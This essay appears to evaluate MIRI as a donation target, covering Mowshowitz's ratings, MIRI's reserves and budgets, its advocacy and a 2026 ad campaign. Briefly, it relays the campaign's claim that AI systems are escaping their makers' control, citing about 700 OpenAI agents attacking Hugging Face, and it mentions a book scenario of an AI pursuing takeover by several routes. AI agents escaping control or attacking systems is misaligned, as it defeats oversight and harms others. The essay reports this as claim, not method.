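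In a later post, *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Mowshowitz calls Yudkowsky and Soares overconfident and thinks alignment is less difficult than they believe. His reasons are related to those of John Pressman, a critic who argues that developers have already solved the problem of getting human values into a model. Mowshowitz thinks Pressman has a real point but greatly overstates it. He adds that the situation looks pretty grim even if Pressman is entirely right.

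He has less sympathy for the objection that too many things would have to go wrong. Gary Marcus, a well-known sceptic about current AI, complained that the book's story is a series of improbable events, which makes the whole very unlikely. Mowshowitz replies that the AI in the story tries several routes and keeps backup plans, so one failed move wouldn't make people safe.

This reply also bears on the simple calculation in which four steps at 90% each give a 66% chance of disaster. That figure covers only the book's route to disaster. Mowshowitz worries a lot about another route, in which people keep control of a superintelligence but its power destabilises the world or kills them anyway. Yudkowsky and Soares seem to regard that as a good problem to have. Someone who agrees with Mowshowitz should add something to the 66%.

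The practical dispute is over smaller measures. A critic writing as Nomads Vagabonds argued that people who fear an apocalypse should propose only policies that politicians already take seriously, since even a 1% reduction in risk is worth having. Mowshowitz answers that this depends on whether such policies work. He says it makes sense for Yudkowsky and Soares to ask for the halt, because they think smaller measures would barely help. Mowshowitz thinks these measures can help more than that, and that anyone who agrees should pursue them "while also noting you would support the larger ask".

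By the autumn of 2025 he was prepared to support a halt, though he would not have made it his only request. He wrote that even if he put the existential risk at only 10–20%, as the blogger Nostream does, he would favour not building superintelligence for a while, provided there was a way to do that. This is compatible with his remark about PauseAI if he was thinking about timing, since he could oppose stopping all AI progress in 2024 and still want nobody to build a superintelligence. MIRI would stop progress well before superintelligence, because it doesn't trust anyone to know where that point is.

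In December 2026, while discussing advances in code-breaking in *AI #197*, Mowshowitz (2026) warned that AI will gain abilities nobody considered in advance. He thinks some may have "rather terrifying consequences", especially if American companies' closed models did not have a large lead. A pause by the United States alone would use up that lead, so anyone who shares this worry has a reason to prefer an agreement that also binds China, as MIRI proposes.

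Clara Collier objects to this sort of qualified support. In Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, she notes that Mowshowitz and another prominent blogger, Scott Alexander, recommend the book to general readers while being much less certain of its main premise. She thinks people are tempted to welcome anything that draws attention to AI risk, and that they give the details too little weight. She writes that more mainstream safety organisations see MIRI as rejecting valuable work in favour of policies that governments can't implement and that would wreck the world economy if they did.

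Mowshowitz thinks extreme claims open up a discussion in which other people can defend milder ones. He admits that opponents will try to discredit all regulation by pointing to the most extreme demand, but says they would find or invent such a demand anyway. He cites the abolition of slavery and the imposition of communism and fascism as evidence that large demands can succeed. But the radicals won in all of these cases, so to know whether MIRI's campaign makes a modest law more likely, one would also have to look at radicals who lost, and at whether they caused the moderates to lose too.

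### High confidence, but only if you agree

Mowshowitz may be confident that MIRI is a good way to pursue its strategy, but leave donors to decide whether the strategy is right. That would explain why he has high confidence in MIRI yet says only some people should pick it, which otherwise seems odd if high confidence means that MIRI is at least a good pick.

His own wording supports this reading. Above the list of organisations, he highlights those he has the highest confidence in "if your goals and model of the world align with theirs". When he decides whom to leave out, he asks whether an organisation is a poor choice within its own cause and approach. He adds the same condition for organisations with lower ratings. He gave PauseAI medium confidence in 2024 and told readers who disagreed with it that they had better options. He gave Apart Research, which runs hackathons on AI safety, low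 confidence in both years and said it made sense only for people who believed in the plan. If the rating already included his agreement with the plan, he would have less need to add the condition each time.

Mowshowitz also said, without conditions, that MIRI "should be funded". He probably meant that the world is better off if somebody argues MIRI's case well, and that the people who believe the case should pay for it.

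On this reading, MIRI's High rating is no reason to donate for someone who expects ordinary alignment research to succeed. For someone already convinced that only a halt will do, it is mild reassurance that MIRI is a sound organisation to back. People who roughly agree with Mowshowitz are in an awkward position, because they share MIRI's fear but not its low opinion of smaller measures. Taken literally, "if and only if" means they should give elsewhere.

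Some of them may prefer the mathematics that MIRI stopped paying for, which he recommends separately. Eisenstat Research is Sam Eisenstat and a colleague, whom Mowshowitz describes as doing research at MIRI. The ALTER project supported the mathematicians Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, who had to find other funding for their research agenda when MIRI changed course. In 2025 he listed their group under a new name, CORAL, and gave a separate entry to ALTER Israel, which works on AI safety and biological risks. He rated his confidence in both research groups as high in both years and estimated that each could use about $250,000 to $2 million.

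Mowshowitz has his own reasons for supporting this field and doesn't simply accept MIRI's judgement about it. He thinks humanity's chances would be better if people could build advanced AI on some foundation other than "inscrutable giant matrices", and few people are working on one. He doesn't expect enough progress to matter in the typical case, and he worries that researchers will write papers nobody reads, but he thinks the attempt is worth the money. He says he hasn't had time to study Kosoy's theoretical questions properly, so his high confidence in her group can't come from having checked the mathematics.

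### His ties to MIRI, and the age of his advice

MIRI's *Top Contributors* page lists Mowshowitz as a past contributor, with a total of $25,010. MIRI counts donors as recent if they gave at least $500 in the past five years, and it last updated the lists in April 2026. So unless he gave anonymously, he gave MIRI less than $500 in the five years before that update, a period that includes both of his recommendations.

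This is at most a mild conflict of interest. He doesn't profit when other people give to MIRI, and his old donations mainly show that he once thought it worth his own money. SFF has also given MIRI about $3.4 million over the years, but he discusses his work for SFF openly throughout the guides. MIRI's entry has no conflict-of-interest note in either year, which is odd because he is careful about conflicts elsewhere. In the entry on Lightcone Infrastructure, Mowshowitz discloses that he sits on the board of its former parent organisation and has known everyone involved for a long time. He also warns readers that the Good Ancestor Foundation helps to handle the funding for his writing. A sentence about his donations to MIRI would have been easy to add and would have told readers that he was assessing it as a former supporter.

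Mowshowitz published no 2026 edition of the guide. In *Giving Tuesday* (Mowshowitz, 2026), posted on 1 December, he wrote that he had not had time to renew it and instead offered an update on his giving and top picks. The post also contains a fundraising letter from his nonprofit, Balsa Research, which works to repeal a law restricting shipping between American ports. He gave particular attention to Lightcone Commons, a new platform from Lightcone Infrastructure. Donors can follow the recommendations of paid evaluators, and those who want to fund the same project split the cost in proportion to how much each is giving in that round. The platform uses methods that its makers helped develop for SFF.

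The 2025 entry is a year old. Mowshowitz warned at the time that his funding estimates might be out of date by the time anyone read them, and told donors whose gifts would be large relative to an organisation's needs to check with it first. MIRI's Funding Needed rating is the part of the entry most likely to be out of date, because a single large gift could change it.

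## Does MIRI need donations, and what has it done with them?

MIRI received such a gift in early 2026, within a few months of the 2025 guide, when Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz gave it $10 million. That is more than it had spent in any recent year. Whether MIRI can still make good use of a small donation depends on how much money it had before the gift and how fast it is spending now.

### The money before 2026

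MIRI spent between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2023. Spending peaked in 2020, when the staff was largest, and was lowest in 2022, after MIRI had scaled back its research. Large gifts in 2020 and 2021 meant it didn't need a fundraiser after 2019. It planned one for the end of 2024 but dropped it because it was on course to spend only $5.6 million that year and its investments had done well. MIRI (2024) expected to finish the year with $16 million, enough for just over two years, and told supporters it wasn't "in urgent need of more funds".

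Mowshowitz rated MIRI's Funding Needed as High at about the same time. That rating is compatible with MIRI having two years of reserves, since an organisation with reserves can still have a use for more money. But a donor who saw only the rating could easily have thought that MIRI was short of money.

A year later MIRI was short of money, at least by its own standard. MIRI (2025) expected to have spent about $7.1 million in 2025 and to have $10 million left. It likes to hold two years' spending in reserve, and the median projection for its 2026 budget was $8 million, so it was $6 million short. It tried to raise that amount in its first fundraiser in six years, with a stretch target of $10 million to pay for faster hiring and more experiments. SFF offered to match the first $1.6 million that other donors gave, so those donors needed to give $4.4 million to reach the basic target.

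Donors gave $1.8 million, about 41% of that. With SFF's match, the total was $3.4 million, or 57% of the target. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) calls this the strongest fundraising result in its history, although nearly half of the money was SFF's. Donors had given only about $515,000 before Christmas Day, and gave $582,000 on 31 December alone. MIRI's first count in January came to just over $1.6 million, so it seemed at the time to have only narrowly secured the full match.

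MIRI hadn't known whether people who had funded its mathematics would also fund advocacy. Of about 350 donors, 155 had given before. They provided 62% of the money, an average of roughly $7,200 each, while the 195 new donors averaged roughly $3,500. So the new strategy kept some old supporters and attracted new ones, but their combined donations would cover less than three months of the 2026 budget.

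### What the two large gifts changed

In January 2026 an anonymous donor offered $2.9 million to complete the fundraiser, and Moskovitz's $10 million followed soon after. Much of MIRI's earlier funding also came from his fortune. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker he largely funded, is the largest donor on MIRI's list of contributors, with $15.9 million in total. Vitalik Buterin, a creator of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, is next with $5.4 million.

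The table adds these sums to the $10 million that MIRI expected to have at the end of 2025 and shows how long the money would last from then. MIRI's median budget for 2026 was $8 million, and it thought spending could rise above $10 million.

| Money counted | Reserves | Runway at $8M a year | Runway at $10M a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new donations | $10.0M | 1.3 years | 1.0 year |
| With the fundraiser and match | $13.4M | 1.7 years | 1.3 years |
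| With the two large gifts as well | $26.3M | 3.3 years | 2.6 years |

At the median budget, the two gifts alone added 1.6 years of funding. MIRI says its reserves "roughly tripled", a slight overstatement, since they grew from $10 million to $26.3 million, or 2.6 times. The new total was still more than $10 million above MIRI's two-year goal.

If MIRI kept its 2026 spending to $8 million, it will finish the year with about $18 million. That would last 2.3 years at the same rate, slightly longer than its runway when it said it had no urgent need for donations. If it spent $10 million, it will have about $16 million, or 1.6 years of runway at that rate, and could reasonably ask for more. None of the six newest posts on MIRI's blog on 3 December 2026 announced a fundraiser or a new budget, so donors can't tell which spending figure is closer.

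Mowshowitz's High rating was clearly right in late 2025, when MIRI was $6 million short. It may still be right in the literal sense, because MIRI could probably find a use for another $2 million by growing. But the shortfall has gone, so the case for giving now depends on plans for expansion that donors haven't seen. If MIRI doesn't expand, an extra dollar will sit in its reserves until some time between mid-2028 and early 2029. That is unattractive to anyone who agrees with MIRI that the next few years may be an especially important window. (The dollar would do some good earlier, since an organisation with deep reserves can hire people without worrying about how to pay them in two years.)

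### Where the money goes

MIRI's median budget for 2026 set aside $3.2 million for outreach, $2.6 million for operations and $2.3 million for research. Research is about 28% of that total, which fits Mowshowitz's remark that it still seems to be a large part of the budget. But MIRI counts most of its governance work, including studies of how inspectors could verify a treaty, as research. It says it supports only "a small amount" of technical alignment work in-house, so a donation to MIRI would pay for very little alignment research.

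Outreach has probably taken a larger share of spending than the budget suggested. In December 2025, MIRI didn't know whether it would hire one or two more communications staff or many more, partly because it didn't know what it could afford. MIRI (2026) reported that the communications team had grown from 5 people to 13 by March, which is the clearest sign of the large gifts' effect.

The bigger team now runs a daily news service, AI StopWatch, which covers jobs, privacy and low-quality AI content as well as extinction. MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) says it hopes that people who come for the ordinary subjects will become more willing to hear about the long-term danger. This differs somewhat from what MIRI told donors in December, when it expected to make less new material and help other people use what it already had, though it also meant to respond more to the news. It did follow the first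 part of that plan to some extent, urging supporters to fill cinemas for *The AI Doc*, a documentary that interviewed two of its staff but that it had no part in making, and offering possible financial help to anyone who wanted to buy out a theatre. The film sold about 80,000 tickets in ten days, and MIRI conceded that it had not reached a critical mass.

The book was another expense. MIRI says that producing and promoting it cost far more than it earned.

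The technical governance team had six papers accepted for a workshop at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026. It offered new researchers an eight-week fellowship that paid $1,200 a week, according to the listing for the *MIRI Technical Governance Research Fellowship*. Its members joined working groups on the EU's code of practice for AI, and one member, Scher, spoke about verification to a scientific board that advises the UN Secretary-General. Until late 2025 the team had mostly studied broad questions, such as whether anyone could monitor the computing power behind frontier AI. It said it would next work on specific measures that a sympathetic politician could introduce immediately. This work seems more useful to the politicians MIRI is now meeting.

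One of them is Senator Bernie Sanders. Yudkowsky, Soares and other researchers briefed him, and he published a video of the meeting. On 30 April 2026 he held an online forum on the threat from AI, where he called for countries to act together and said there had been "no serious discussion about this existential threat" in the Senate. Representative Brad Sherman announced in February that he was pushing for a law on keeping AI controllable, and mentioned the book. MIRI welcomed this but pointed out that his bill is only domestic.

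MIRI also reports that several members of Congress said the book had influenced their thinking, but politicians tend to be polite to people who brief them. Sanders's and Sherman's public actions are stronger evidence, because critics can hold those actions against them. Neither has brought a treaty noticeably closer, and American law limits how much MIRI can lobby because it is a charity.

### The "Do Not Accept" campaign

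In November 2026 MIRI launched an advertising campaign with the creative agency Don't Panic. The campaign's film presents the race to superintelligence as a set of terms and conditions that the public never agreed to. MIRI planned to show the film in cinemas and to put up outdoor advertisements in New York.

The campaign's website, *Do not accept*, lists the terms and asks visitors to sign a refusal. The first term is that AI systems are already escaping their makers' control. As evidence, the site describes the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which about 700 of OpenAI's agents took part. Other terms are that nobody understands how AI systems work and that companies keep breaking their safety promises.

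In *rcc's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user rcc was glad that MIRI was paying for a public campaign but doubted that this one would convince anyone new to the subject. The film states that superintelligence threatens everything people love, but doesn't explain why or say what superintelligence is. Viewers have to visit the website for the argument. rcc didn't object to emotional appeals as such, but thought this one made people feel that extinction is bad, which they already believed, and then asked them to oppose superintelligence without connecting the two.

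Caleb Biddulph replied that many people already distrust AI companies and know from films like *The Terminator* that machines might turn on humans. He thought there were plenty of introductions for people who enjoy arguments, but too few for people who respond to feeling first. Another commenter, rcc, thought the link to *The Terminator* would seem far-fetched to people who know AI mainly as a bad helpdesk chatbot. Seth Herd thought any advertising was better than none, because people take its absence as a sign that hardly anyone cares.

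The website only partly fills the gap. It explains that developers grow AI systems rather than program them. But for the claim that this "will very likely kill everyone", it cites two open letters, an opinion poll and a UN report on the loss of species. The letters and the poll show that many people are worried. The UN report is presumably meant to suggest the missing argument, that a more capable species can wipe out others without meaning to.

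Biddulph and rcc disagree about how strangers will react to a short film. MIRI could find out by showing it to some. In late 2025, MIRI said it needed to hire someone to measure which messages work. A donor asked to pay for more advertising could reasonably request those measurements and the cost of the campaign.

### Should MIRI have to show results?

Donors have been asking for something like this since MIRI changed course. When MIRI posted its 2024 update on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader found it unusual that an end-of-year review contained "barely any details" of what the organisation had done, and asked why anyone should choose MIRI over other groups working on AI risk. A member of MIRI's communications team agreed that the post was light on details and said much of the year had gone into "revving up": hiring, starting new teams and moving to a larger office. They also said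 it was reasonable for donors to wait until MIRI made a proper request for funds the next year.

That request included a budget and a long list of activities, but complaints continued. A commenter on the forum wanted to see several years of outputs alongside their costs, and suspected that MIRI was withholding them because it considered its work dangerous to publish. An employee replied that secrecy wasn't the main reason, and that MIRI wants the freedom to try many unusual things, each with a small chance of working, without justifying every one in advance. The employee added that donors who want to buy a specific, known product should give MIRI less money.

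The commenter wasn't satisfied, objecting that other charities, such as Rethink Priorities and the Clean Air Task Force, also change their projects often but still have to tell funders which ones succeeded and how they know. The employee then said that they personally considered the agent foundations team and the book great successes, and the research push of 2020 and 2021 the right bet, though it produced essentially nothing. The employee could offer little to help an outsider judge future projects, because MIRI intends to do things it has never done before.

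This was a candid answer, and high-variance work is reasonable to fund. But its funders have to judge it by its occasional big successes, and since the change of strategy MIRI has had one obvious candidate, the book. MIRI spent roughly $12.7 million in 2024 and 2025. For that, donors got a bestseller, a draft treaty, two new teams and many meetings. Whether this is good value depends almost entirely on how much the book and the meetings influence governments, which is what the commenter wanted MIRI to help people estimate.

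Michael Dickens, who publishes his reasoning each year before he donates, wasn't put off by this. He reviewed MIRI in November 2025 because he had found no grant-maker he trusted enough to follow. He puts the chance of doom at around 50%, far below Yudkowsky's figure, and wants a worldwide ban on superintelligence until someone proves it safe. He doesn't expect any plan to work, including the ban, but thinks the others are worse.

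Dickens generally prefers advocacy to policy research, but he likes MIRI's policy research better than anyone else's. He thinks most policy groups look for something new to publish, whereas MIRI asks which policies would prevent extinction and what has to happen before governments can adopt them. The book's launch also went better than he had predicted. Finally, he gave MIRI credit for staying among his favourites for ten years, as his second choice in 2015 and a finalist in 2024, because it makes him expect to go on liking it. This record is weaker evidence for other donors than for him, because MIRI was doing mathematics in 2015. Like Mowshowitz, he seems to trust the people at MIRI even though their work has changed completely.

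He still planned to give his $40,000 to PauseAI US, which organises protests and letter-writing campaigns. The group was small, no grant-maker supported it, and he thought hardly anyone else was doing that work. He decided this when MIRI was still $6 million short of its goal.
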